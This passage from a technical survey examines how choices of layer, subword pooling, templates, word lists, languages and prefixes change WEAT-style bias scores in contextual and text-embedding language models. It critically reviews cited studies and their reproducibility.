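Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to isolate grammatical gender so they could remove it. They used about 6,000 Spanish and 6,000 French inanimate nouns, reasoning that most of the gender in such words is grammatical. They took vectors from the last layer, averaged them across each word's subwords, and used the difference between the average masculine and feminine vectors as the grammatical gender direction. Removing this direction should make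 the inanimate nouns look less gendered but keep pairs such as *actor* and *actriz* apart.

Neutral templates gave a purer direction for grammatical gender than Wikipedia sentences, which also carry social associations, such as descriptions of the moon (*luna*, feminine) as soft and emotional. Using the difference between averages to find the direction worked better than using either of two trained classifiers. Running the career and family test before and after removing this direction would show how much grammar contributes to a Spanish score.

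The Dutch pronoun *zij* means both "she" and "they", so *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis, 2020) leaves it out of its word lists. A transformer could distinguish the two meanings in a full sentence, where the verb usually differs (*zij is* for "she is", *zij zijn* for "they are").

### Ten methods in 24 languages

*Global Voices, Local Biases* translated six WEAT tests: flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, career and family, math and arts, science and arts, and mental and physical diseases. It left out the tests with European American and African American names, which mean little in most of the 24 languages. Its main transformers were XLM-R and DistilmBERT, a compressed version of multilingual BERT.

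The table lists the paper's ten extraction methods, with the scores each gave on math, arts and gender in Tagalog. The published table doesn't name the transformer, but the scores fit the text's description of the multilingual one.

| Source of the vector | Subwords | d, Tagalog |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | mean | 0.26 |
| Layer 0 | first | −0.29 |
| Second-to-last layer | mean | −0.03 |
| Second-to-last layer | first | −0.20 |
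| Mean of all layers | mean | 0.16 |
| Mean of all layers | first | −0.24 |
| Last layer, [CLS] | – | 0.84 |
| Last layer | mean | −0.65 |
| Last layer | first | −0.12 |
| fastText | – | 0.80 |

Only the [CLS] score is significant (p = 0.03), and it supports the usual stereotype of men and math. With ten methods, one such result could easily be due to chance. The researchers instead stress the negative scores, which link math more with women, because a model trained only on Tagalog also gave significant negative scores. Their Tagalog annotator agreed to some extent that people there make this association.

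### The sensitivity criterion

To choose among the ten methods, the researchers defined a quantity that they call bias sensitivity. For method i, it is

ρᵢ = (1/6) Σⱼ (1/4) Σₖ Vᵢⱼₖ

Here j indexes the six tests and k the four word sets in each test. Vᵢⱼₖ is the variance of the cosine distances (1 minus the cosine similarity) between all pairs of words in one set. For the men's names, it measures how much the distances between pairs such as John and Paul or John and Mike vary. The researchers reason that a method with a higher variance responds more to changes in the word lists, such as those from translation.

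Layer 0 had the highest sensitivity, followed closely by fastText. The mean of all layers with subwords averaged came next, and the researchers used it for their main results because they wanted contextual vectors. The [CLS] vector usually had very low sensitivity, so they consider it a poor choice for WEAT.

They present sensitivity as a rule of thumb for comparing methods, not as a measure of bias. It has serious flaws even for that purpose, because WEAT compares words from different sets, while sensitivity uses only the distances within each set. If each of the four sets collapsed to a single vector, sensitivity would be 0, but d could still reach its maximum of 2.

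Unlike d, sensitivity also depends on scale. If anisotropy shrinks all differences between cosines to a tenth of their size, sensitivity falls to a hundredth of its value. The low sensitivity of [CLS] may therefore only mean that its vectors are all very similar. The unstable template results of Delobelle and colleagues are a better reason to avoid [CLS].

Bad vectors can raise sensitivity. Suppose every pair of the eight men's names has a cosine of 0.6, so the variance is 0. If two names then get faulty vectors at right angles to each other and to the rest, 13 of the 28 pairs have a cosine of 0 and the variance rises to 0.09. The method looks more sensitive because it represents two names badly, so high sensitivity doesn't show that a method measures bias better. Human ratings of word similarity, which Vulić and colleagues used in six languages, would be a more relevant test of the vectors.

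### Reversals between methods

Chinese and Japanese scores are consistently positive when the vectors come from the transformer's hidden layers, but mixed or negative when they come from layer 0 or fastText. The comparison between layer 0 and the hidden layers is especially informative because both belong to the same model. Choosing a method by its sensitivity is a problem in these languages, because layer 0 and fastText are the most sensitive methods but their scores disagree with those from the hidden layers about the direction of bias.

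The researchers also wrote new tests, including one on ableism that compares how close insults and words for disabilities are to female and male terms. A positive score means that insults are more closely associated with female terms and disability words with male terms. In Chinese, the score was significantly negative when each word's vector was taken from its first subword, but there was no significant bias when it was the mean of the subword vectors.

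This may be because DistilmBERT shares its vocabulary with multilingual BERT, which treats each Chinese character as a separate token. The words for *woman* (女人) and *girl* (女孩) both start with a character that means "female", followed by one for "person" or "child". Taking the first subword could sharpen the contrast between female and male terms, but it also keeps only the first character of the words for disabilities, so neither method is clearly better for this test.

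Arabic results on the same test depended on which layer and token the vector came from. Layer 0 and the last layer's [CLS] vector showed less association between women and insults, while the other methods gave a significant positive score.

Some of the significant results must be due to chance. Six tests in 24 languages give 144 scores for each method, and a score counts as significant if p is below 0.05 or above 0.95. About 14 of the 144 would be significant even if no model had any bias. A reversal that appears across several tests, as in Chinese and Japanese, is more convincing than a single score.

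### One language or a hundred

A measurer working in Thai or Turkish can often choose between a multilingual model and one trained on that language alone. The table compares DistilmBERT with single-language BERT models on several tests:

| Language | Test | DistilmBERT | Single-language BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | flowers and insects | 1.06 | −0.63 |
| Turkish | flowers and insects | 0.08 | 0.69 |
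| Turkish | instruments and weapons | −0.16 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | flowers and insects | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| Chinese | instruments and weapons | 1.55 | 1.51 |
| Chinese | career and family | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Chinese | math, arts and gender | 0.96 | 1.11 |
| Chinese | science, arts and gender | 0.94 | 0.98 |

In Thai, both scores are significant, but they point in opposite directions. The researchers prefer the Thai model's result, in which insects are more pleasant than flowers, because many Thais consider certain insects a delicacy. This argument is weak because their Thai annotator described eating insects as common but did not connect it with liking or disliking them, and even a fondness for edible insects wouldn't easily make insects in general more pleasant than flowers. Poor vectors in the Thai model could produce the same score. The model's result on instruments and weapons would be a useful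 check because that test doesn't involve food.

The Turkish results favour the single-language model more clearly, since it passes both control tests and DistilmBERT passes neither. In Chinese, the two models give similar results except on the career and family test, where only DistilmBERT's score is significant. That test has few names, so a gap of 0.47 could be noise.

*Global Voices, Local Biases* concludes overall in favour of single-language models, but its results for Indian languages support this only partly. The Hindi and Marathi models had the strongest results on career and family, while the multilingual DistilmBERT usually gave larger scores in Punjabi and Telugu. IndicBERT, which covers twelve Indian languages, generally showed the least bias, so scores don't fall steadily as models cover more languages.

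The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the number of languages, because the models differ in training text and vocabulary too. DistilmBERT has six layers, half as many as BERT-base, so even taking the mean of all layers is not quite the same method in both kinds of model.

### Dutch and German

Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis ran the career and family test on six sets of static Dutch vectors, using the English names. FastText scored 1.53, a word2vec model scored 1.75, and two sets trained on web text scored 1.87 and 1.77. The other two sets, trained on the Sonar corpus, scored 0.73 and 0.53, and neither was significant.

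For the transformers, they used translated SEAT templates and the vector at the special first token. BERTje scored 0.67, which is significant, and RobBERT scored 0.19, which is not. They conclude that contextual vectors show less bias than static ones. But BERTje's score falls between the two Sonar scores, so a static model can also score that low, depending on its training text.

The ranking of the two transformers also reverses when group terms such as *male* and *son* replace the names, with BERTje scoring 0.35 and RobBERT 0.55. The choice of list therefore changes which Dutch model appears to link men with careers more strongly.

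Static and contextual results agree better in German. Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki, in *Evaluating Labor Market Biases Reflected in German Word Embeddings*, compared fastText with the [CLS] vector of a German BERT on nine tests. Five of the word lists came from a workshop on bias in hiring or built on its results.

| Test | fastText | German BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity, business and children | 1.26 | 1.04 |
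| Productivity and age | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Tradition, communication and migration | 0.67 | −0.14 |
| Hobbies and gender | 1.46 | 1.11 |
| Productivity and gender | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| Study subjects and gender | 1.74 | 0.58 |
| Rationality, emotion and gender | 1.43 | 0.98 |
| Math, arts and gender | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Science, arts and gender | 0.11 | −0.36 |

Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki report a strong correlation between the two models, and the correlation for the effect sizes in the table is about 0.8. The models are similar mainly in which stereotypes are present. Six tests are significant in both models, and the correlation among those six is about −0.2. That figure is very uncertain with so few tests, but it provides no evidence that the same stereotypes are strongest in both models.

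Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues later found the same six stereotypes in a second German BERT, but at different strengths. The second model scored 0.43 on productivity and age, where the first scored 1.00, and 0.95 on productivity and gender, where the first scored 0.55. The researchers also ran the career and family test on German fastText vectors and got 1.67 with one translation and 1.49 with another. Neither German study gives a BERT score for that test.

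Translation affects the smaller scores too. On the math, arts and gender test, *Are We Consistently Biased?* reported 0.46 for German fastText vectors, twice the 0.23 in the table. Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki suggest that word choice could explain the gap. For *dance*, one list has the verb *tanzen* and the other has the noun *Tanz*.

### Swedish and English

Sahlgren and Olsson, in *Gender Bias in Pretrained Swedish Embeddings*, compared the 100 most common men's names and the 100 most common women's names in Sweden with typically male and female occupations. Instead of computing WEAT, they counted how many names were closer on average to the male occupations:

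| Model | Men's names closer to male occupations | Women's names closer to male occupations |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 91% | 99% |
| fastText | 4% | 100% |
| ELMo | 96% | 49% |
| Multilingual BERT | 37% | 76% |

In Swedish, fastText almost perfectly reverses the gender stereotype, while word2vec places nearly all names closer to male occupations. Sahlgren and Olsson note that the two algorithms differ only in fastText's use of word pieces. But the models were also trained on different texts, so word pieces may not explain the reversal. Multilingual BERT also tends to reverse the stereotype, but its tokenizer may be partly responsible. The tokenizer splits the man's name *Henrik* into *hen*, the Swedish gender-neutral pronoun, and *##rik*, which resembles the word for "rich".

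The differences between men's and women's names disappeared when Sahlgren and Olsson turned each name into a company name by adding *Aktiebolag* ("limited company") and compared it with real company descriptions. The shares for men's and women's names were then within about one percentage point of each other in every model. The added word and the long descriptions probably masked the effect of the names, as templates can in SEAT.

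Katsarou, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Shanahan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Contextualized Embeddings*, found less gender bias in Swedish than in English, but their comparison doesn't use word vectors. They trained mT5, the multilingual version of T5, to rate how similar two sentences are. They gave it pairs such as "He is walking" and "The nurse is walking", and repeated each pair with *she* in place of *he*. In Swedish, the ratings for *he* and *she* did not differ significantly for any of 50 occupations. In English, the base and large models associated jobs such as nurse and receptionist with women. The Swedish training data was a machine translation of the English data, and they warn that their method may detect bias more easily in English.

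Researchers took the vectors of *he* and *she* from the last encoder layer of the English T5 in 149 sentences and averaged the differences to get a gender direction. In the base and large models, *nurse*, *receptionist* and *homemaker* were closer to *she*, and *programmer*, *engineer* and *surgeon* were closer to *he*.

Katsarou and colleagues cite the nearly constant distance and angle between *he* and *she* across sentences as evidence that this direction is stable, but the direction can change even when both stay the same. If *he* is at (1, 0) and *she* at (0, 1) in one sentence, and they swap places in the next, the distance and angle are unchanged but the gender direction is reversed. Comparing the 149 difference vectors with one another would have tested stability directly. The occupations do fall where one would expect along the average direction, which suggests that it captures gender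 in English. Katsarou and colleagues did not repeat this analysis with mT5, so it can't show whether Swedish has a similar direction.

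## Extracting vectors from generative models and text embedding models

Generative language models such as GPT-2 and Llama read from left to right, so the vector at each position reflects only that token and the ones before it. The result of an association test therefore depends on where the word appears in the sentence and on whether the researcher uses the word's own vector or the vector at the end of the sentence. In Tan and Celis's experiment, switching between the two reversed the sign of the larger GPT-2's score on the test that measures how male and female names are associated with career and family words.

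Developers train text embedding models to return a single vector for a whole text, mainly for use in search. These models leave researchers fewer choices about how to extract a vector, but add the choice of an instruction to place before the text.

### Context from one side only

In BERT, the vector for *nurse* depends on all four words in both "The nurse is here" and "Here is the nurse". In a left-to-right model, it depends on every word of the second sentence but only on *The* and *nurse* in the first, so "The nurse is a man" would give *nurse* exactly the same vector as "The nurse is here". If the sentence is supposed to affect the word's vector in a left-to-right model, the word has to come late in the sentence.

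Three of SEAT's eight templates begin with the name, so they all give it the same vector, one without any context. The set therefore yields only six different vectors for the name, and the one without context makes up three eighths of the data. GPT-2's tokenizer normally attaches the preceding space to a word, so *Adam* at the start of a sentence and *Adam* after *is* are different tokens. The tokenizer may also split a rare name differently in the two places.

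The top-layer vector at each position is trained to predict the next token. After "The nurse" this is probably a verb, and after "Here is the nurse" it could be a full stop, so the two vectors for *nurse* may differ for reasons that have little to do with nurses. The top-layer vector at a word could also miss part of a stereotype, because some of the information may sit at the token before it. *BiasEdit* (2025) traced which internal states of GPT-2 medium contribute to its preference for stereotyped sentences. In the upper layers, the token just before the stereotyped word was strongly linked to bias. In the lower layers, the small networks that process each position separately mattered most, with a peak at layer 5. This tracing was not an association test, so it is only indirect evidence that extracted vectors miss part of a stereotype.

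### The last token, the mean and repetition

Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text, so researchers often use it to represent the text. The last token is *nurse* in "Here is the nurse" but *here* in "The nurse is here", where its vector may encode more about being present than about nurses. If the sentence ends in a full stop, the vector comes from the full stop.

Averaging over all tokens can make sentences with different meanings appear too similar. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, give the example of two sentences that both begin "She loves summer", where one continues with a dislike of the heat and the other with the warm evenings. The first three vectors are identical in both, which brings the averages closer together. Using only the last token's vector avoids this problem, but when Springer and colleagues added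 one random token to the end of each sentence, last-token vectors from Mistral-7B no longer reliably identified the more similar of two sentences.

To remedy this, Springer and colleagues give the model the sentence twice, with a request to rewrite it, and average the vectors of the second copy only. The vector for the second *nurse* can then reflect "is here" from the first copy. This raised Mistral-7B's average score on a set of standard embedding tasks by nearly ten points without further training. They did not measure bias, and anyone using their method in an association test would also have to check whether the wording of the request affects the result.

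Later studies disagree on the best method. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that last-token vectors get much worse as the text gets longer, while averaged vectors stay stable. *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites earlier findings that averaging works less well than the last token in left-to-right embedding models. Both could be right if embedding training teaches a model to collect information at the last token, which ordinary generative models are not trained to do.

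Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) compared pooling methods in a bias measurement in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on harmless text and another on harmful text, and made intermediate versions by averaging the two models' weights in different proportions. They used a score based on SEAT to detect which versions had become more biased in their answers. The score compares how close sentences about a group are to positive and negative sentences. They measured detection by the ROC AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen case of increased bias above a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is chance.

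| Pooling, final layer | SEAT-based score | Anchor-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.778 | 0.964 |
| Largest value in each dimension | 0.791 | 0.882 |
| Last token | 0.760 | 0.882 |

The anchor-based score developed by Jeliński and colleagues describes each sentence by its cosines with 1,000 fixed sentences and compares these lists of cosines. Pooling hardly affected the SEAT-based score's ability to detect a change. However, two methods can detect changes equally well and still give different amounts of bias for the same model, which the comparison doesn't cover. Jeliński and colleagues write that pooling and layer selection "deserve a systematic study".

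### Warmth and competence in twelve models

Schuster and colleagues placed words on scales of warmth and competence in twelve models, ten of which read from left to right. They had Llama 3 write up to five example sentences for each dictionary word and told it to avoid names and gendered pronouns. For the words that define the scales, the prompt usually included a definition so that the sentences would use the right sense. They then averaged each word's vectors over its subwords, its sentences and all layers, including layer 0.

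The table shows how often a new word fell on the correct side of each scale:

| Model | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| BERT-base | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 0.66 | 0.33 |

Other researchers had earlier reached 0.85 and 0.86 with static fastText vectors, and none of the twelve models exceeded those values on either scale.

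GPT-Neo's accuracy of 0.33 is worse than guessing, mainly because the cut-off was zero, with any word above it counted as competent. A large component shared by all of a model's vectors can push most words to one side of zero. After Schuster and colleagues subtracted the average position, GPT-Neo's accuracy rose to 0.71 for competence and 0.76 for warmth.

To measure gender bias, they placed 100 women's names and 100 men's names on the same scales, using neutral templates such as "This is" followed by the name. All twelve models showed a significant difference on at least one scale. Women's names generally scored higher on warmth and men's names on competence. In GPT-Neo, however, women's names scored higher on both scales, and in OLMo the difference in competence was not significant. A shared component can't explain GPT-Neo's result, because comparing the two groups cancels that component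 out.

Llama-3-8B's accuracy was fairly stable from layer to layer. Gemma-2B's varied widely with both the layer and the sentences, though the cut-off at zero also lowered its accuracy. The gender differences mostly kept the same direction throughout each network, but the first and last layers sometimes reversed it. This is a concern because many researchers use only the last layer, where a score could have the opposite sign to the scores in most of the network. Jeliński and colleagues used only the last layer, as did *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), which applies SEAT to large language models.

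### The vector for "person" in chat models

In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues' method to four chat models. They measured how twelve adjectives, such as *white* or *black* and *tall* or *short*, changed the pleasantness of the word *person* after them. The design suits left-to-right models because *person* comes last, so every adjective before it can affect it.

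First they tested four ways of pooling subwords by correlating the scores of single words with people's ratings of pleasantness:

| Model | First subword | Mean | Largest values | Last subword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The last subword was best in every model. The first was far behind in three of the four, as expected, since it can't draw on the rest of the word. This is some of the clearest evidence on extraction from recent generative models, and it is a reason not to carry over the first-subword method from BERT.

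Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a model becomes less biased when it reconsiders an answer. Each model first judged whether a description of a person fitted common expectations. In a second message, they asked it to avoid stereotypes and repeated the description. They compared the vector for *person* before and after this request. The variance of its pleasantness across all the descriptions fell by 73% to 88%, depending on the model. The two conditions diverged in the middle to deep layers. Disabling any single layer near that point changed the final result little, so no one layer seems to be responsible.

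The effect sizes for individual categories improved much less than the variance. They moved closer to zero in only 53% of cases for Llama-3.1 and 70% for Qwen2.5, and in every model some categories became clearly more biased. Variance can improve more than effect sizes because it depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every pleasantness score would cut the variance by 75% but leave the effect sizes unchanged.

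The variance may also be smaller because the model processes text from left to right. In the second message, *person* comes after the whole earlier exchange, so the twelve adjectives are a smaller part of the text its vector can draw on. The variance fell by an average of 69% even without explicit guidance to avoid bias. Testing a neutral second message of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from reconsidering and how much from the extra text.

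### Models trained to return one vector

A text embedding model learns from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Training moves the vectors of paired texts closer together and those of unrelated texts apart. Developers usually optimise cosine similarity, which makes these models better suited to WEAT than BERT or GPT-2. This training also tends to reduce anisotropy, as in the SimCSE models, although whitening still changed those models' scores.

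The developers of a text embedding model have normally already chosen the layer and the pooling. Google's EmbeddingGemma lets every token draw on the text on both sides of it, as BERT does (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025, *EmbeddingGemma*). It averages the vectors from the last of its 24 layers and passes the average through two further transformations, so its output isn't the vector of any layer. Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding models read from left to right. They add a marker at the end of the text and return the last layer's vector at that marker (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3 Embedding*).

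Schechter Vera and colleagues also trained versions of EmbeddingGemma with other kinds of pooling. Average benchmark scores ranged only from 52.6 to 53.6, and mean pooling scored highest. But each version was trained with its own pooling, so these results don't show that a user could safely change the pooling of a finished model.

The measurer must still choose the vector's length and whether to use an instruction prefix. Both families let users shorten the vector, in EmbeddingGemma's case from 768 numbers to 512, 256 or 128, and a WEAT score could change with the length. An instruction prefix is a short text that tells the model what task the vector is for. Qwen3 Embedding uses one before search queries but not before documents, while EmbeddingGemma uses a different prefix for each. An association test has no queries or documents, so the measurer must decide whether to put a prefix before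 the names, the attribute words, both or neither.

### Job postings in two embedding models

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, ran WEAT on a Gemma and a Qwen3 embedding model. Their targets were 20 job postings with "agentic" language, such as *competitive* and *decisive*, and 20 with "communal" language, such as *collaborative* and *supportive*. The attributes were eight male and eight female words, including *he*, *she*, *son* and *daughter*. A positive score means the agentic postings were closer to the male words.

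| Text | Gemma embedding | Qwen3 embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Job title | 1.42 | 1.45 |
| Full description | 1.01 | 1.45 |

All four scores are significant. The agentic titles included *Regional Director* and the communal ones included *Patient Care Coordinator*, so the title scores may reflect who usually holds these jobs as much as the style of the language. Kitahara and Yamaguchi don't mention a prefix when they describe the test, and they did not test names against career and family.

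In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's main experiment, six chat models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Female candidates averaged 6.72 for agentic postings and 7.53 for communal ones. The difference was smaller and not significant for male candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi caution that the embedding models are different from the chat models whose behaviour they tested, and they treat the WEAT scores as indirect evidence.

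The results for job titles support that caution, because a strong association in one model's vectors did not predict how the chat models rated the same titles. The titles scored as high as the descriptions or higher on WEAT, yet when the chat models saw only the title, the language of the posting had no significant effect on their ratings for either gender.

Agreement between two models may not extend to others. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) compared how several popular models associate professions with gendered words. The models shared some stereotypes, such as linking nurses with women and CEOs with men, but for other professions the size and even the direction of the bias depended on the model and on the gendered words used.

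### How a prefix could change the score

A prefix that added the same amount to every name's association would leave WEAT's effect size unchanged, but one that affected the groups differently could change it. In the first example with four names, where d was 1.55, adding 0.05 to only the women's associations would lower d to 1.04.

In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tried about 50 prefixes on eight embedding models, including EmbeddingGemma and two sizes of Qwen3 Embedding. They tested how well the models matched science questions with answers and sentences with their translations. Relevant instructions usually did better on average, but unrelated ones often did just as well. For one model, a string of random key presses was among the best prefixes for the science questions. In seven of the eight models, the prefixes that moved the question's vector least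 tended to give the best results on that task.

This suggests that a prefix can move a vector without making it represent the task better, which is a reason to report WEAT scores both with and without a prefix. But Myntti and colleagues measured average movement over many questions. They did not measure bias or whether a prefix moves men's and women's names by different amounts.

No published experiment seems to vary the prefix in a text embedding model and repeat an association test. Such an experiment would take little compute, because the career and family test needs only 32 short texts. A researcher could compare no prefix, a relevant instruction and random key presses, placing each before the names, the attribute words or both. If the random string changed the effect size d as much as the relevant instruction did, the change would be weak evidence about gender.

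## Checking that a score can be repeated

Researchers have tested male and female names against career and family words at least three times using BERT's [CLS] vector and SEAT-style templates, with different results. Husse and Spitz list −0.34 as the original SEAT result, apparently for the 12-layer model (the 0.08 quoted earlier is for the 24-layer one). Tan and Celis got −0.74, and Husse and Spitz got 1.05 when they repeated the test.

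A score can change because of the sampled sentences, the word lists, the extraction method, the random numbers used in training the model or an error in the code. Anyone who runs enough tests will also get some statistically significant results by chance.

### An error that spread with the code

Husse and Spitz traced the strange ELMo scores in two earlier studies to a single line of code. The function that computes ELMo's vectors takes a list of words, but May and colleagues' program passed it the whole sentence as one string. The software treated every character as a separate word, so "This is John." became 13 words, counting the spaces. Tan and Celis built on the same program, so their code had the same error.

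The table gives the original career and family scores, followed by the scores from the repeat. OPT and BLOOM are newer left-to-right models that the original studies didn't include.

| Model | SEAT, sentence vector | SEAT, target-token vector | CEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | −0.38 → 1.38 | −0.10 → 1.41 | 1.31 → 1.43 |
| BERT | −0.34 → 1.05 | 0.67 → 0.47 | 0.41 → 0.35 |
| GPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.39 → 0.12 | 0.34 → 0.03 |
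| OPT | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| BLOOM | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

With the error fixed, ELMo went from almost no significant results to significant results on all eight tests that Husse and Spitz ran. The warning signs were that ELMo had failed the flowers and insects control with the target-token vector, scoring 0.01, and that Guo and Caliskan had published a career and family score of 1.31 for the same model.

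No such error explains BERT's change from −0.34 to 1.05. Husse and Spitz call their BERT results "slightly diverging", but a shift of 1.39 isn't slight. They suggest that cleaned-up templates and a different version of the model are responsible, which may be right. Across the four tests in both sets of results, BERT's scores changed by an average of 0.75 with the sentence vector and only 0.12 with the target-token vector. This fits Delobelle and colleagues' finding that [CLS] scores depend heavily on the template.

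GPT-2's target-token scores were much less repeatable than BERT's. For mental and physical diseases, the score went from 0.77 to −0.90. Husse and Spitz can attribute this change only to the templates or the model version.

### How closely CEAT repeats

CEAT scores were the most repeatable overall, and Husse and Spitz report that their scores differ "only marginally" from the originals. This is true for ELMo, where scores changed by about 0.1 on average over six tests. For BERT, the average change was 0.26, and the diseases score fell from 0.40 to 0.02. Husse and Spitz attribute the variation to the random sampling of Reddit comments.

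Their own tables point to a different cause, the pooling of subwords. The main repeat averaged the subwords of each word. Husse and Spitz also ran CEAT with only the last subword, and those BERT scores are much closer to the originals:

| Test, CEAT on BERT | Original | Repeat, mean subword | Repeat, last subword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Mental and physical diseases | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
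| European American men and African American women, stereotyped traits | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| The same groups, traits specific to the combination | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The average change over the six tests drops from 0.26 to 0.09 with the last subword and rises to 0.41 with the first. Husse and Spitz say in an appendix that Guo and Caliskan used the first subword, but these figures fit the last one much better. If Guo and Caliskan did use the last, CEAT repeats well on BERT as long as the extraction method stays the same. Pooling doesn't explain every change, though, because GPT-2's career and family score fell from 0.34 to about 0.03 whichever subword was used.

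The original figures in this comparison are also Guo and Caliskan's scores for fixed sentences. With randomly drawn sentences, they reported 0.92 for BERT on career and family, and the repeat's score was far from that.

The number of sampled sentences seems to matter little once there are enough. Husse and Spitz ran SEAT with 1,000 Reddit comments per word, then with 100, and got scores of similar size.

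### What happened when the choices varied

Husse and Spitz then changed one choice at a time. These are BERT's career and family scores:

| Words and text | SEAT, sentence vector | SEAT, target-token vector | CEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, templates | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Names, Reddit comments | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Group terms (such as *man* and *woman*) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The group terms appeared in templates for SEAT and in Reddit comments for CEAT. All nine scores are positive, so the direction of BERT's bias is stable within this study, but its size varies, with the highest score almost six times the lowest.

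Templates generally gave larger effects than Reddit comments in the more contextual models. OPT's sentence-vector score, for example, fell from 1.29 to 0.39 when Reddit comments replaced templates. Reddit comments gave more statistically significant results, especially with target-token vectors. Husse and Spitz take this as a sign that real text reveals subtler biases. A simpler explanation is that 1,000 comments per word provide far more data points than a few templates, which lowers the p-values.

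*Sentence or word vectors.* They conclude that sentence vectors give smaller effects, and fewer significant ones, and recommend word vectors. Their tables strongly support this for CEAT, where the sentence vector gave the smaller effect in absolute size in 36 of 40 comparisons. With templates it did so in only 24 of 40, and BERT's career and family score is one of the exceptions. The Reddit comments used in CEAT contain much more unrelated material than a template such as "This is John.", so it makes sense that their sentence vectors dilute the name more.

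Which biases appear strong also depends on which of the two vectors is used. Across the eight tests, BERT's sentence-vector and target-token scores in templates had a correlation of −0.44. Eight tests are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but one set of scores clearly can't be substituted for the other.

Husse and Spitz saw no apparent effect of choosing the first, last or mean subword. That holds for BERT on career and family, where the target-token scores were 0.46, 0.48 and 0.47 because hardly any of the words are split, but not for the test that links European American men's names and African American women's names with stereotyped traits. On that test, BERT scored 1.36 with the first subword, 1.49 with the mean and 0.09 with the last. GPT-2 scored 0.83, −0.52 and −0.28. When Husse and Spitz tried to limit this test to words in BERT's vocabulary, no usable lists remained,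 so the test's scores depend largely on split words.

The fourth method, introduced by Kurita and colleagues, uses BERT's predictions instead of the cosine similarity between its vectors. It hides the target word in a sentence that also contains an attribute word and records the probability BERT gives the target. It then hides both words to get the target's probability without the attribute word. The association is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.

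Kurita and colleagues shortened the gender lists to *he*, *men*, *boys*, *she*, *women* and *girls*, and got a career and family score of about 1.1. Husse and Spitz got a non-significant 0.54 with the short lists and a significant 1.00 with the sixteen names. The probability method also fails on rare words when their probabilities are too small for the computer to represent. With Reddit comments, it produced a score for only three of the eight tests. Husse and Spitz prefer cosines for this reason, though they compared them with only one probability method.

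### Changing the word lists

Using group terms instead of names lowered BERT's career and family score under every method, and lowered ELMo's from about 1.4 to between 0.3 and 0.6. Husse and Spitz still recommend group terms for gender, because names also carry information about age and ethnicity. That is a fair reason, but a study that uses group terms can't be compared with one that used names.

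Even removing split words from the lists to avoid the pooling problem can reverse the measured bias. With CEAT on BERT, the test of European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words gave 0.20 with the full lists and −0.17 with only the words in BERT's vocabulary.

Static vectors show the same sensitivity. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers. In one experiment, they measured how close several published lists of words representing women were to unpleasant words, both in vectors trained on reviews of romance novels and in vectors trained on reviews of history books and biographies. The two genres hardly differed with some lists, but with others the gap was large enough for a researcher to conclude that one genre portrays women more negatively.

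Some of the lists had obvious problems. One list for domestic work included *mom*, which builds gender into the category being tested. The unpleasant words in WEAT include *cancer*, which may occur more often in text about some groups for reasons other than prejudice.

WEAT's p-value can't show whether sixteen other names would give a similar score, because it comes from re-dividing the sixteen chosen names. Antoniak and Mimno recommend testing alternative lists for the same concept.

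Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the original experiments from the published description because the code wasn't available, and again found that scores varied greatly between lists for women. They needed a long email exchange with Antoniak to fill in missing details, and never matched the reported vocabulary sizes.

### Training the same model again

Training BERT involves chance, so a published BERT is one of many possible outcomes. For *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) trained five copies each of BERT-base and BERT-large. The copies of each size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. On SEAT, effect sizes were often positive for some of the five copies and negative for others. Yet the copies performed almost identically on ordinary tasks. For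 example, the BERT-base copies averaged 91.2% on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

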